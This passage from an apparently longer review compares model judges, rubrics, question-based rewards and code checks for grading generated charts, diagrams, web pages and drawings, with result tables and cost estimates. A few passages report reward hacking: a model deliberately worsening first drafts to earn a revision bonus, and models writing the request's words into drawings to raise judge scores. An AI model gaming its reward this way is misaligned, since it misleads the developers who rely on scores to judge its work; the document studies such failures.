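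For training, a judge mainly needs to put several attempts at the same request in the right order. *RULER* tested this on drawings. Three models of different strength each made one drawing for each of 300 requests, and people rated all 900. A judge with a rubric ordered 88% of the pairs for the same request as people did, excluding ties, compared with 77% for an automatic aesthetic score and 76% for CLIP. The judge's task is harder in training, because one model makes all the attempts and they are likely to differ less.

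### Rules, a judge, or both

For *MM-ReCoder*, Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to copy charts, using two rewards taken from *ChartMimic*. The first, a code score, compares text, layout, chart type and colour. The second is a score out of 100 from a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025). They varied the weights of these two rewards and gave a further weight of 0.1 to a reward for replies in the right format.

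| Weight on rules | Weight on judge | Code score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 83.9 | 83.8 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 78.2 | 83.8 |

Each reward mainly raised the test score that resembles it. The code score is almost the same measure in training and testing, and GPT-4o grades the same six aspects as the judge. The table therefore shows that the training worked, but is weaker evidence that readers would prefer the charts. The judge does add something the rules lack, since the rules alone had given full marks to a chart with overlapping text.

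A weight of only 0.1 on the judge produced most of the gain in GPT-4o's score. This may follow from the formula, which divides by the standard deviation. When several charts have equal rule scores, only the judge's score separates them, and the division cancels out its weight, so 0.1 has the same effect as 0.7.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the SFT Plateau*, used the same judge model with different rules. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate example programs, but increasing the number of examples from 2 million to 2.8 million did not improve it further. Reinforcement learning then raised its scores again.

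| Reward | Training charts | Code score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | 73.0 | 77.6 |
| Rules | 22,000 | 78.1 | 82.7 |
| Judge | 22,000 | 79.1 | 84.0 |
| Rules, then rules and judge | 22,000 + 5,500 | 78.6 | 83.8 |
| Rules, then rules and judge | 22,000 + 11,000 | 79.5 | 83.8 |

In Chen and colleagues' study, training with the judge alone worked slightly better than training with the rules alone, even on the code score. In *MM-ReCoder*, the judge alone did almost seven points worse than the rules alone on that score. The results probably differ because the rules in *MM-ReCoder* were nearly identical to the test, while Chen and colleagues' rules were applied to the program's text and allowed data values to be off by 5%. Much of the apparent advantage of rules in *MM-ReCoder* may therefore come from training on the measure used in the test.

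Training with the judge added about a point but took 5.6 times as much computing time as training with the rules, which is why Chen and colleagues start with rules and add the judge later. The later stage also gave the model more training charts, but they report that training with rules alone had stopped improving the model by 22,000 charts, so the extra charts probably don't explain the gain.

### Ten small questions instead of one score

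*CharTide* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge's overall score with factual questions. GPT-5 wrote ten for each original chart: one on the chart type, one on the layout, three on the text, three on data values and two on style. One of the text questions is a trick, such as whether the title contains "2050" when it doesn't. During training, Qwen3-VL-30B answers the questions from the generated copy alone, and the reward is the share it gets right. Zheng and colleagues kept only charts for which the same model could correctly answer at least nine of the ten questions when shown the original, so that a wrong answer would usually mean a faulty copy.

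They compared this reward with two alternatives, a judge's overall score and visual similarity. To measure visual similarity, a model called WebSSL turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the reward depends on how closely the two lists match.

| Reward | Programs that ran | Code score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 94.3% | 79.3 | 86.4 |
| Overall judge score | 95.5% | 79.9 | 89.0 |
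| Questions | 96.5% | 80.4 | 89.3 |
| Visual similarity | 96.4% | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| Similarity + judge score | 96.0% | 80.3 | 90.9 |
| Similarity + questions | 96.7% | 81.7 | 91.6 |

The combination with questions did best on all three measures. Used alone, the questions beat the judge score by only 0.3 points on GPT-4o's score and 0.5 on the code score, and they did no better than visual similarity. The paper gives two different GPT-4o scores for the starting model, 86.4 and 87.4, a larger gap than several of the differences in the table.

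Zheng and colleagues argue that judge scores are unstable, citing a drop in the code score from 80.5 to 80.3 when they added a judge score to visual similarity. That drop is too small to support the claim, and GPT-4o's score rose by 1.1 points at the same time.

The difference between the two combined rewards has better support. On the 600 test charts, the model trained with questions scored an average of 1.41 points higher than the one trained with the judge score (p = 0.027). A gap this large would be unusual if the two models were equally good. The chart type score was 2.5 points higher, while the gains for layout (1.6) and colour (1.8) could be chance. If the 1.41 is the average of the code score's four parts, the text score must have been about 0.2 lower. Zheng and colleagues also report that 77 of the 600 charts improved by more than 10 points, but not how many got worse by that much.

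This comparison is an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system and keeps the rest fixed. It can show that two trained models differ on a set of test charts. The p-value accounts for variation between charts but not between training runs. Two runs with the same reward could also differ by a point, and only repeated training would show how often that happens.

The questions are also not fully objective, because a vision-language model answers them and GPT-5's instructions called for a tolerance of at least 5–10% on data values. The model being trained could draw one bar slightly wrong, or badly wrong if no question covers it, and still earn full marks.

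### Why averaging many answers helps, and when it doesn't

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniDiagram*, used yes/no questions to train models that write code for flowcharts and other diagrams. They argue that averaging many answers gives a steadier reward than a single verdict. If each of N answers has variance σ² and the correlation between any two answers is ρ, the variance of the average is

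σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Averaging ten uncorrelated answers cuts the variance to a tenth of that of a single answer, but at a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 0.55. Errors could easily be correlated, for instance when small text makes several labels hard to read. Averaging also doesn't remove a consistent bias. In *OmniDiagram*, "yes" always counts as correct, so a judge that tends to answer "yes" would overrate every diagram. The trick questions in *CharTide* give some protection against this.

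Training with questions as the reward raised the score of *OmniDiagram*'s smaller model from 72.5 to 77.9 for drawing diagrams from a description, and from 58.3 to 61.9 for editing them. The score for copying existing diagrams barely changed, from 61.8 to 61.9, because it averages two measures that moved in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 gave the pictures higher scores after training, but the code became less similar to the reference code. The lower similarity is not necessarily a loss, since different code can draw the same diagram.

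Replacing the judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B changed these averages by less than three points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the questions matter more than the size of the judge. A comparison of two models from the same family is weak evidence for this, although the second model uses only a small part of its network for each word.

### A model trained to list differences

Another way to get a better reward is to train the judge. In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare an original chart, table or drawing with a copy and list every difference, with its type, place and severity. GPT-5-mini supplied the training labels. The reward falls as the total severity of the differences rises, and a copy gets an extra point if it renders.

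They used this reward to train Qwen3-VL-8B and compared it with two older rewards, DINO and TEDS. DINO measures visual similarity, much as WebSSL does. TEDS is a rule-based score that compares the structure and text of a table's code with the correct version.

| Reward | Charts (average score) | Tables (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 76.8 |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| TEDS rule | – | 74.8 |
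| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 |

Training on visual similarity worked nearly as well as training on Visual-ERM for charts but made tables much worse. Almost everything that matters in a table is in the exact text, and changing a digit hardly affects the overall look.

With the TEDS rule, the reward rose steadily during training, but the test results barely improved or got worse. Liu and colleagues think the model was exploiting the rule. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had learned to exploit TEDS should also have scored higher on TEDS in the test, and this one gained only 0.3 points on each of two benchmarks. It may instead have learned peculiarities of the training tables.

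Visual-ERM is far from accurate. On a benchmark of 1,335 image pairs, its lists of differences had a strict F1 score of 42 out of 100, compared with 41 for Gemini 3 Flash, 33 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was built from. GPT-5-mini helped label both this benchmark and Visual-ERM's training data, which may favour Visual-ERM. Training with Visual-ERM still worked, because the reward uses only the total severity and GRPO needs only a rough ordering of the attempts, so a judge that misses many individual faults can still give a useful reward. The main results do not include training with an ordinary judge as the reward, so they do not show how much Visual-ERM's special training adds.

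### Web pages that do not render

A copied chart can be compared with the original, but a request for a web page usually includes only a description. In *ReLook*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write web pages from descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored each page using the request, the code and three screenshots taken about a second apart to capture movement.

If any of the screenshots is invalid, the reward is zero. Without this rule, a judge that also reads the code could give credit for reasonable-looking code that displays nothing. But a group in which every page fails gives no training signal, because all the rewards are equal. At the start of training, only about 40% of pages rendered, so Li and colleagues added an instruction to every prompt to write code that a browser can display. By the end, about 80% rendered.

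On 300 test tasks, the judge's reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 21.6 to 24.9 out of 100, and the zero rule raised it further to 25.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the pages, and any page without a valid screenshot automatically got zero. The gain from 24.9 to 25.8 could therefore come entirely from more pages rendering, rather than from pages looking better.

The model could also revise a page after reading the judge's comments, but some revisions were worse than the original. When Li and colleagues penalised these, the model learned to revise less often. They then switched to accepting a revision only if it scored higher than every earlier version, with up to ten retries, and the average test score rose to 27.9.

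That rule can let through false improvements when the judge is noisy. If ten revisions are exactly as good as the original and their scores differ only by chance, at least one will score higher than the original in 10 out of 11 cases. Scoring the winning revision a second time would filter out many of these, but *ReLook* does not do this.

### A rubric for each drawing

In *RULER*, the judge scores drawings against criteria written for each request, without needing a correct drawing for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the request and writes six criteria: two on content, two on form and composition, and two on style and finish. The judge scores each criterion between 0 and 1, and the reward is the weighted average Σws / Σw, where s is a criterion's score and w is its weight.

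The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with three different rewards and had GPT-5-mini score the results from 0 to 1 with one general rubric.

| Reward | Illustrations | Icons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| CLIP, aesthetic and preference scores | 0.464 | 0.262 |
| General rubric | 0.660 | 0.591 |
| Rubric for each drawing | 0.693 | 0.683 |

The test used the general rubric, which should have favoured the model trained on it. The model trained on individual rubrics still did better, which is more convincing than if it had done better on the rubrics used to train it. Most of the improvement on illustrations came from using any rubric, while writing a separate one for each drawing mattered more for icons.

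### When the score rises and the quality does not

The second row of that table shows the effect of training too hard on a weak measure. The aesthetic score for icons rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but the rubric score fell below that of the untrained model. The drawings filled with overlapping strokes and repeated decoration, and their code grew from about 300 to 6,300 tokens. The aesthetic score comes from a small classifier developed for natural images, so this case does not show that a vision-language judge would fail the same way.

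Another experiment in *RULER* did involve such a judge. The researchers replaced the rubrics with stricter ones that concentrated on structure and left out style. The model began to write words from the request into its drawings, even though a separate rubric item penalised this. Its illustrations scored 0.536 under the general rubric, well below the normal version's 0.693 but still above the untrained model's score. Through training alone, the model had learned a trick that also worked in the FRAME tests, where writing the instruction on a picture raised the average score from all eight judges.

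Badly designed bonuses can cause similar trouble without any judge. Tang and colleagues trained one version of *MM-ReCoder* using only rule-based scores. The model drew a chart, saw the result and revised it, earning a small bonus if the revision scored higher. It learned to make its first drafts worse so that the revisions would earn the bonus. The share of first drafts whose code ran fell from 92% to 65%, while the final charts were about as good as before.

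Researchers cannot detect such problems from a rising reward. To check for them, Zheng and colleagues plotted *CharTide*'s rewards per working program and found that they kept rising. They say this "strongly refutes" the idea that the model was exploiting the reward. The plot does rule out that the rewards rose only because more programs ran, but they would also keep rising if the model had learned to fool the judge.

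Most of these projects score the final results with a different judge, which is a better check. GPT-4o scored the charts in *CharTide* and *MM-ReCoder*, GPT-4.1 the diagrams, Gemini 2.5 Pro the web pages and GPT-5-mini the drawings. Using a different judge exposes tricks that work on only one model, but it is less useful for finding blind spots that judges share, which may be common. In the tests on Chart2NCode, the scores of two small open judges followed GPT-4o's much more closely than people's.

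Results on measures that involve no judge can differ from judged scores. In *ReLook*, training on the judge's reward alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's judged scores on all six sets of visual tasks, but the share of web programming tasks on which it passed the unit tests fell from 65.0% to 63.3%. The drop may be chance, since Llama-3.1-8B improved on both measures. With the full method, Qwen's pass rate rose to 67.5%, and in a blind comparison on 100 tasks, people preferred its pages on 50 and the untrained model's on 20.

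People also compared *RULER*'s drawings with those of other systems on 150 requests. They preferred *RULER*'s drawing to the untrained model's on 122 requests and the untrained model's on 14, so the training clearly improved the drawings. The result against VectorFusion, an older system that optimises each drawing separately, was 73 to 64, which is too close to show a real preference. GPT-5-mini, however, had scored *RULER* well above VectorFusion, by 0.69 to 0.61 on illustrations and 0.68 to 0.51 on icons. One possible reason for the difference is that training against a rubric raised the rubric score more than the quality people see.

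## What grading costs at scale

One verdict on a chart costs between a thirtieth of a cent and about ten cents at late-2026 prices, depending on the model and on how much it reasons. Providers charge per token, and tokens that the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. The cost of one call is therefore

(image tokens + prompt tokens) × input price + (reply tokens + reasoning tokens) × output price

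Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives an exact rule for counting image tokens. Claude divides a picture into patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each patch counts as one token:

image tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

An 800 by 600 pixel chart takes 29 × 22 patches, or 638 tokens. Recent Claude models accept up to 4,784 tokens per image and shrink anything larger. Other providers use similar rules. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image takes 1,369 tokens under Anthropic's rule and 1,229 in the worked example of OpenAI's *image cost calculator*.

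The table uses the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and invented but realistic token counts. The request and rubric take 900 tokens, the chart takes 638, and the judge's reply, which contains a reason and a score, takes 300. The last column adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the reply.

| Judge | Input price per million | Output price per million | 1,000 verdicts, no reasoning | 1,000 verdicts, with reasoning |
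|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $24.30 | $104.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $12.15 | $52.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $6.08 | $26.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.30 | $1.30 |

Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists the same price for Gemini's reasoning as for its replies, and the last column assumes this is also true of Claude. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, so the size of the model affects the cost much more than the choice of company.

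With Opus 5.5, the image accounts for only a fifth of the cost without reasoning and a twentieth with it. Doubling the chart's width and height raises the image to 2,494 tokens, which adds 0.7 cents, the price of about 370 output tokens. To save money, a developer should therefore cut reasoning before resolution. This may not hurt accuracy, since more reasoning did not always help the judges in FOCUS.

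Anthropic halves both prices for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer. It also gives a large discount on recently processed material kept in a cache, which makes worked examples affordable. In *ChartJudgeBench*, four worked examples made capable judges stricter. If each example has two charts of the size above, the eight images add 5,104 tokens, which cost 2 cents per verdict with Opus 5.5, or 0.1 cents when read from the cache at 5% of the normal price. The examples have to come before the chart being graded because the cache stores only the start of a prompt. The cache expires after five minutes or an hour.

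### How the format multiplies the calls

Scoring 20 charts individually takes 20 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 20 × 19 = 380 calls, each with two images. With Opus 5.5 and no reasoning, this raises the cost from $0.24 to $5.59.

Few developers need all of those comparisons. Finding out which of two systems draws better charts takes two judge calls per request, whether the developer scores each chart separately or compares the pair in both orders. Pairwise comparison costs only slightly more, because each call includes a second picture, and judges did best on planted errors in this format. A developer can also rank 20 systems with 38 calls per request by using one as a fixed baseline and comparing the other 19 with it in both orders, but two systems that always beat the baseline will look equally good.

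Grading each criterion separately and repeating runs also multiply the cost. A judge that grades six criteria in separate calls, and takes a vote of three runs on each, makes 18 calls per chart, or 360 for the 20 charts. Putting all the criteria in one prompt avoids most of these calls, but several of the small judges that Laskar and colleagues tested failed when prompted this way.

### What researchers have paid

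Web pages cost far more to grade than charts because the judge has to use them. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) has 1,526 tasks in building, editing and repairing websites. For the 326 building tasks, the judge is an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It opens the finished site in a real browser, works through a checklist by clicking and typing, and writes small test programs to confirm what it sees. For edits and repairs, the judge examines the code changes, error logs and before-and-after screenshots.

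The researchers compared three judges with human graders on 200 samples.

| Judge | Cost per task | Correlation, building | Correlation, editing | Correlation, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | $4.66 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | $2.34 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | $1.02 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

At these rates, grading one model on the whole benchmark costs about $7,100 with Opus, $3,600 with Sonnet and $1,600 with Haiku. These totals are rough because Lei and colleagues give one average for all tasks, and grading in a browser session presumably costs much more than grading from screenshots.

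They chose Opus because they considered a benchmark worthless without a reliable judge. For building tasks, Opus's higher correlation with human scores cuts the unexplained variation in those scores from 23% to 14%. That improvement is worth paying for when two models are close, but it matters less when comparing Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 67 overall, with the best open model, which scored 41.

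How a judge works can affect the cost of grading as much as its price does. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 looked for bugs in 102 web applications that Claude had written. The model saw screenshots in both conditions, but it controlled the browser by writing scripts in one and by using a simulated mouse and keyboard in the other.

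| | Scripts | Mouse and keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per project | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| Model calls, all projects | 3,912 | 5,982 |
| Tokens, all projects | 0.89 billion | 1.96 billion |
| Cost, all projects | $181 | $311 |
| Recall score | 42.6 | 32.9 |
| Precision score | 38.3 | 27.8 |
| Correct pass/fail verdicts | 83.3% | 82.4% |

Recall is the share of a project's known bugs that the model reported, and precision is the share of the model's reports that matched a known bug, both averaged across projects. A project without bugs scores either 0 or 1.

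Scripts were both better and cheaper because one script can carry out a long series of actions and return the results together, whereas each click or keystroke tends to need another model call and another screenshot. Scripts can also reach states that are hard to reach by clicking and typing. In a shooting game whose boss appears after two minutes, GPT-5.5 wrote code that moved the game's clock forward.

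The ten-point gap in recall is probably real, since the score had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points over five runs with scripts. The gap in pass/fail verdicts is only one project, and neither method was much use for those verdicts. Of the 102 projects, 79 had bugs, so failing every project would have been right 77% of the time. The model wrongly failed 12 of the 23 clean projects when using scripts and 14 when using the mouse.

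The dollar totals look too low. Anthropic charges $0.50 per million cached tokens for Opus models of that generation, so 0.89 billion tokens would cost $445 even if all of them were cached. Hong and colleagues may have had a discount, or counted tokens differently from the provider. The cost ratio between the two methods is more trustworthy than either total.

The model normally received a short document describing each project's features, and without it the recall score fell from 41 to 27. The document was only a few pages long, so it added very little to the cost of testing, which used millions of tokens.

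Ning and colleagues timed a judge and a saved program that graded data instead of pictures, using 24 results from web services. The median time for a single verdict was 0.58 seconds with the program and 20.69 seconds with the DeepSeek Flash judge, about 36 times as long. This comparison excludes the time it took to write the program.

### What the code costs

Running a programmatic check on a chart adds almost no cost, because the software has to draw the chart whether a check or a vision-language model grades it. Most of the cost is paying people to write the check, test it on charts that should pass and charts that should fail, and repair it when the plotting library changes. A rule that an axis must start at zero might take an hour. Checks that compare every value, colour and label across many chart types could take weeks.

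A model can now do much of the work of writing a checking program. Ning and colleagues paid a median of 1.7 cents for a program from DeepSeek Flash and 7.7 cents for one from DeepSeek Pro. In API fees, a program became cheaper than having a model judge each item afresh after a median of 12 verdicts with Flash and 10 with Pro, although the number varied from 2 to 36 between programs. Even an hour-long coding session with Opus 5.5 costs only 58 cents in Anthropic's own example, which assumes 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens.

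These figures exclude the human labour of making sure the program works. That step is necessary because model-written checks often reject valid work, and some reject everything.

### When code becomes cheaper

A judge has a starting cost as well, since somebody should compare its verdicts with known answers before relying on it. Let W be the cost of writing and testing the check, V the cost of validating the judge, and c and j the cost per item of the check and the judge. For N items, code costs W + cN and the judge costs V + jN. The two are equal when

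N = (W − V) / (j − c)

Suppose a developer's time costs $100 an hour. Writing and debugging a set of chart checks takes 40 hours, so W is $4,000. Validating the judge means labelling 200 charts at three minutes each, so V is $1,000. A check costs a hundredth of a cent per chart. If the judge is Opus 5.5 with reasoning, at 5.2 cents per chart, the break-even point is $3,000 / $0.052, or about 58,000 charts.

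The next table applies these assumptions to a small benchmark and a training run. The benchmark has 200 requests and ten models, which makes 2,000 charts. The training run has 22,000 requests, as many as in the main experiments of *Breaking the SFT Plateau*. Assuming eight attempts at each request, that makes 176,000 charts.

| Grader | Break-even point | Total for the benchmark | Total for the training run |
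|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 58,000 charts | $1,104 | $10,179 |
| Opus 5.5 without reasoning | 249,000 charts | $1,024 | $3,139 |
| Haiku 5.5 with reasoning | 2.5 million charts | $1,003 | $1,229 |
| Hand-written code | – | $4,000 | $4,018 |

For the benchmark, using any of these judges costs about a quarter as much as using code, and labelling accounts for nearly all of the judge's cost. For the training run, code is much cheaper than Opus with reasoning but more expensive than the other two judges. Researchers usually train more than once, and five runs would cost about $46,900 with Opus and reasoning, compared with $4,088 with code.

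The result depends heavily on W. If a model writes the checks in ten one-hour sessions, for about $6, and a developer spends ten hours testing them, W falls to $1,006 and code becomes cheaper than Opus with reasoning after about 110 charts. For a simple rule that takes an hour to write, W is smaller than V, so the formula gives a negative number and code is cheaper from the first chart.

A check that works for only one task has to recover its cost on that task. If writing it takes half an hour, or $50, excluding validation, it becomes cheaper than the judge after about 11 attempts at a task where the judge costs $4.66 per attempt, as in *WebCompass*. For a chart that costs 5.2 cents to judge, breaking even takes about 960 attempts.

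The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes. If the judge misgrades ten more charts per hundred than the code does, and each wrong verdict wastes 50 cents of someone's time, the judge's cost rises by 5 cents per chart. That halves the first break-even point, to about 29,000. If the code makes more mistakes than the judge, the break-even point rises.

### Smaller judges and falling prices

Running a small open model is one way to lower j. Laskar and colleagues calculated that ChartJudge-2B, the small judge they fine-tuned, needs a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, while judges with 7 billion parameters need 24 GB. In mid-2025, renting a suitable card cost $0.30 to $0.50 an hour for ChartJudge-2B and $0.70 to $0.90 for the larger judges.

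The small judge's measured speed was 110 tokens per second, and the larger ones' was 63. At $0.40 an hour, a 300-token reply from the small judge costs 0.03 cents. A whole verdict from Haiku 5.5 now costs the same in the first table, so saving money is no longer a strong reason to run such a small judge, at least if it grades one chart at a time, though keeping confidential charts inside the company still is.

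The speeds are also uncertain. Laskar and colleagues measured them on a different card from the one they priced. In another of their tests, the small judge generated only 3.7 tokens per second on a powerful A100 card, and the same reply would take 81 seconds at that rate. The software that runs a model can evidently affect its speed more than its size does.

Hosted models have become much cheaper. Claude Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, nearly four times as much as Opus 5.5. At Opus 4.1's prices, the same money would have covered about 15,000 charts in the first example instead of 58,000. Haiku's input price fell from $1 to $0.10 per million tokens between versions 4.5 and 5.5.

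Per-token prices slightly overstate how far costs have fallen, because Anthropic changed how its models split text into tokens with Opus 4.7, and the same text can now take up to 35% more tokens. Prices can also rise. Google Cloud ended a promotion on December 1, 2026, which doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon to $4 and $20. A team that had budgeted for either model at November's prices would have needed twice as much money for the same grading in December.

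### Waiting for the verdict

At 20.69 seconds each, 3,800 verdicts take about 22 hours if they run one after another. The saved program would finish in 37 minutes. The difference hardly matters for a benchmark, because a developer can send a hundred requests at once and have the results in a quarter of an hour.

Training is more sensitive to delay, because the software usually needs the scores before it can update the model. Even if the judge grades every attempt in parallel, a 20-second wait at each of 1,000 updates adds nearly six hours, during which expensive hardware may sit idle. Developers can shorten the wait with Anthropic's fast mode, which produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the standard price. Batch jobs cost half the standard price, so the same Opus 5.5 verdict can cost four times as much in fast mode as in a batch.

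### When the judge is withdrawn

A programmatic check from 2024 will still give the same score in 2030 if someone has kept the code and the right version of the plotting library. A hosted judge is available only as long as its provider offers it. Anthropic has retired Claude Haiku 3.5 from its own service, although two other cloud platforms kept it. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and will run customers' existing fine-tuned models only until it withdraws their base models, so a company that trained its own judge there will lose it.

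The judge model can also change while the grading code stays the same. Two of the names on OpenAI's price list are aliases, which the company will point to newer models as they come out. If a benchmark uses an alias for its judge, its scores could rise just because the judge has changed.

Reproducing a score exactly is hard even while the model is still available. Setting the temperature to zero used to remove some of the randomness, but according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default.

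Once a judge model is no longer available, new scores are not comparable with old ones, and the only sound remedy is to regrade the old outputs with the new judge. Regrading the 2,000 charts in the small benchmark costs about $100 with Opus 5.5, plus another $1,000 to validate the new judge. For the ten models in *WebCompass*, regrading would cost about $71,000 at the Opus 4.5 rate. This is possible only if the researchers saved the charts or websites, not just their scores.

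Open models avoid this problem because anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can run the same judge years later. A developer may therefore accept a somewhat less accurate open judge for a benchmark that has to last, and use the best hosted model for scores that are only needed in the short term.

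## Combining models with code, and testing the judge first

Code checks and model judges tend to miss different faults, so a grader that uses both can catch more than either alone. The simplest arrangement is to run the code checks first. A chart fails at once if its code crashes or it shows the wrong data, and the judge scores only the rest. *VisEval* works this way, with GPT-4V rating readability after code has checked the data.

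The earlier example of 100 charts, 20 of them correct, shows how much this can help. On its own, Gemini-3-Pro would pass about 19 correct charts and 34 faulty ones. Suppose code first catches half of the 80 faulty charts. If the judge passes the other 40 at the same rate as faulty charts in general, it passes 17 of them, and the share of passed charts that are correct rises from 36% to 53%. This also saves 40 calls to the judge.

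However, a valid chart now has to pass both graders. If the code accepts 95% of valid charts and the judge 94%, and their mistakes are independent, together they accept 89%. A strict first step can reject far more valid work. The rules in *AGENTREWARDBENCH* accepted only 56% of successful web runs, so running them first would have rejected the other 44% before a judge saw them. The first step should contain only checks that almost never reject valid work, such as whether the program runs. A developer can use abstentions like VeriCUA's or wide conformal intervals to find the cases that remain doubtful and send them to a person.

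### Function by script, appearance by judge

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractScience*, divided the work by type of fault. Their benchmark asks models to write 150 interactive science demonstrations, such as a damped spring with sliders, from a plan that lists every control and what it should do. The grading has three steps:

1. A script operates each control as a user would and checks that the page changes as planned. A test passes only if every check in it holds.
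2. Another script puts the demonstration into a known state and takes a screenshot.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the screenshot with a picture of an existing demonstration, using a checklist of five or six points, and gives a score from 1 to 5. If the script could not reach the required state, the score is 0.

GPT-5 had the highest judge's score of the 30 models tested, 57 out of 100, but passed only 39% of the function tests. For four models, the researchers correlated the two scores across problems and got values between 0.06 and 0.31. They conclude that the two scores measure different things, which is probably right, although noise in the function scripts would also lower the correlation. When people watched the scripts run on 30 problems, the scripts behaved correctly 87% to 95% of the time, depending on whose program they were testing.

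Scoring a missing screenshot as zero can hide a model's strengths. GLM-4.5 scored 38.6 with the judge and Qwen3-32B 39.7, but the scripts got screenshots from only 71% of GLM-4.5's test cases, compared with 87% of Qwen's. On the cases with screenshots, GLM-4.5 averaged about 55 and Qwen about 45. Publishing the share of cases without screenshots beside the average score avoids this confusion.

To find out what the judge needs, the researchers had experts score 30 outputs and then varied the judge's input.

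| Judge's input | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Screenshot, reference picture, checklist | 0.88 |
| Screenshot, checklist | 0.82 |
| Screenshot | 0.74 |
| Screenshot, reference picture | 0.38 |
| Program code | 0.14 |

Giving the judge a reference picture without a checklist was worse than giving it no reference. Chen and colleagues think the judge then falls back on overall similarity and rewards demonstrations that look right but are scientifically wrong. With 30 outputs, the difference between 0.88 and 0.82 could easily be chance, but the drop to 0.38 is too large to be chance.

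People also inspected 200 of the judge's decisions and found fewer than 5% wrong. The true error rate could still be 8%, and people who check a verdict instead of grading blind may agree with it too readily. The mistakes included misread axis values, valid layouts marked down for differing from the reference, and moving content misjudged from a still picture. Agreement with experts was lower in computer science (0.69) and earth science (0.70) than in chemistry (0.96), though each figure is based on only about six outputs. The researchers attribute the lower agreement to dense screens with several panels.

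The choice of judge had little effect on the ranking. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5 ranked four representative models in the same order as Gemini, though their average scores ranged from 46 to 51.

### The model reads, the code scores

Another way to divide the work between model and code is to use the model only to read the chart. *ChartEval* (Goswami, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4V or Claude Sonnet to turn a chart image into a description in Vega, a language that lists a chart's marks, axes, labels and data points. Software redraws the chart from this description, and GPT-5 compares the result with the original. If the match scores 8 out of 10 or less, the first model tries again, for up to three rounds.

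The system does this for both the generated chart and a correct one, and code compares the two descriptions. Two of its four scores are simple shares:

hallucination rate = elements only in the generated chart / all elements in the generated chart

omission rate = elements only in the correct chart / all elements in the correct chart

If the generated chart has ten elements, the correct one has eight, and seven match, the hallucination rate is 30% and the omission rate is 12.5%. The other two scores, correctness and completeness, use a small language model to measure how similar the descriptions are in meaning. A description with a wrong number may therefore score almost full marks if the rest of its wording matches.

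Three people rated 4,000 charts. The correctness score had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.89 with their ratings, depending on the dataset and the model that drew the charts. The correlation was 0.40 to 0.61 for the two rates and 0.23 to 0.33 for a GPT-4o judge.

The GPT-4o figure of about 0.27 on *ChartMimic* charts looks suspiciously low, since *ChartMimic* itself reported 0.70 for a GPT-4o judge with a detailed rubric. Some of *ChartEval*'s lead may come from comparing a single overall score with human ratings of separate qualities.

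The code's checks can be no more accurate than the model's reading of the chart. On a low-resolution image, GPT-4V invented values and the system missed serious data errors. The linter for misleading charts had the same problem when it relied on a model to read the axes. Models trained specifically to read charts may help. *ChartGalaxy++* (2026) pairs 217,195 infographic charts with descriptions averaging 72 elements each, and uses them to train a 4-billion-parameter model that predicts each element and its position. Code then computes the spatial relations from the predicted positions.

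### Asking questions about the chart

If a reader can't get the right answer from a chart, the chart is faulty, whatever it looks like. Ford, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used this idea to grade charts in *Charting the Future*. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B redrew charts from their data tables, and UniChart, a small chart-reading model, answered questions about them from the ChartQA benchmark. Code then compared its replies with the known answers, accepting numbers within 5%. UniChart's accuracy on the original charts gives a baseline for how well it reads charts without faults.

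| Charts drawn by | All questions | Written by people | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | 64.4% | 35.4% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.0% | 37.1% | 69.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.2% | 23.7% | 55.2% |

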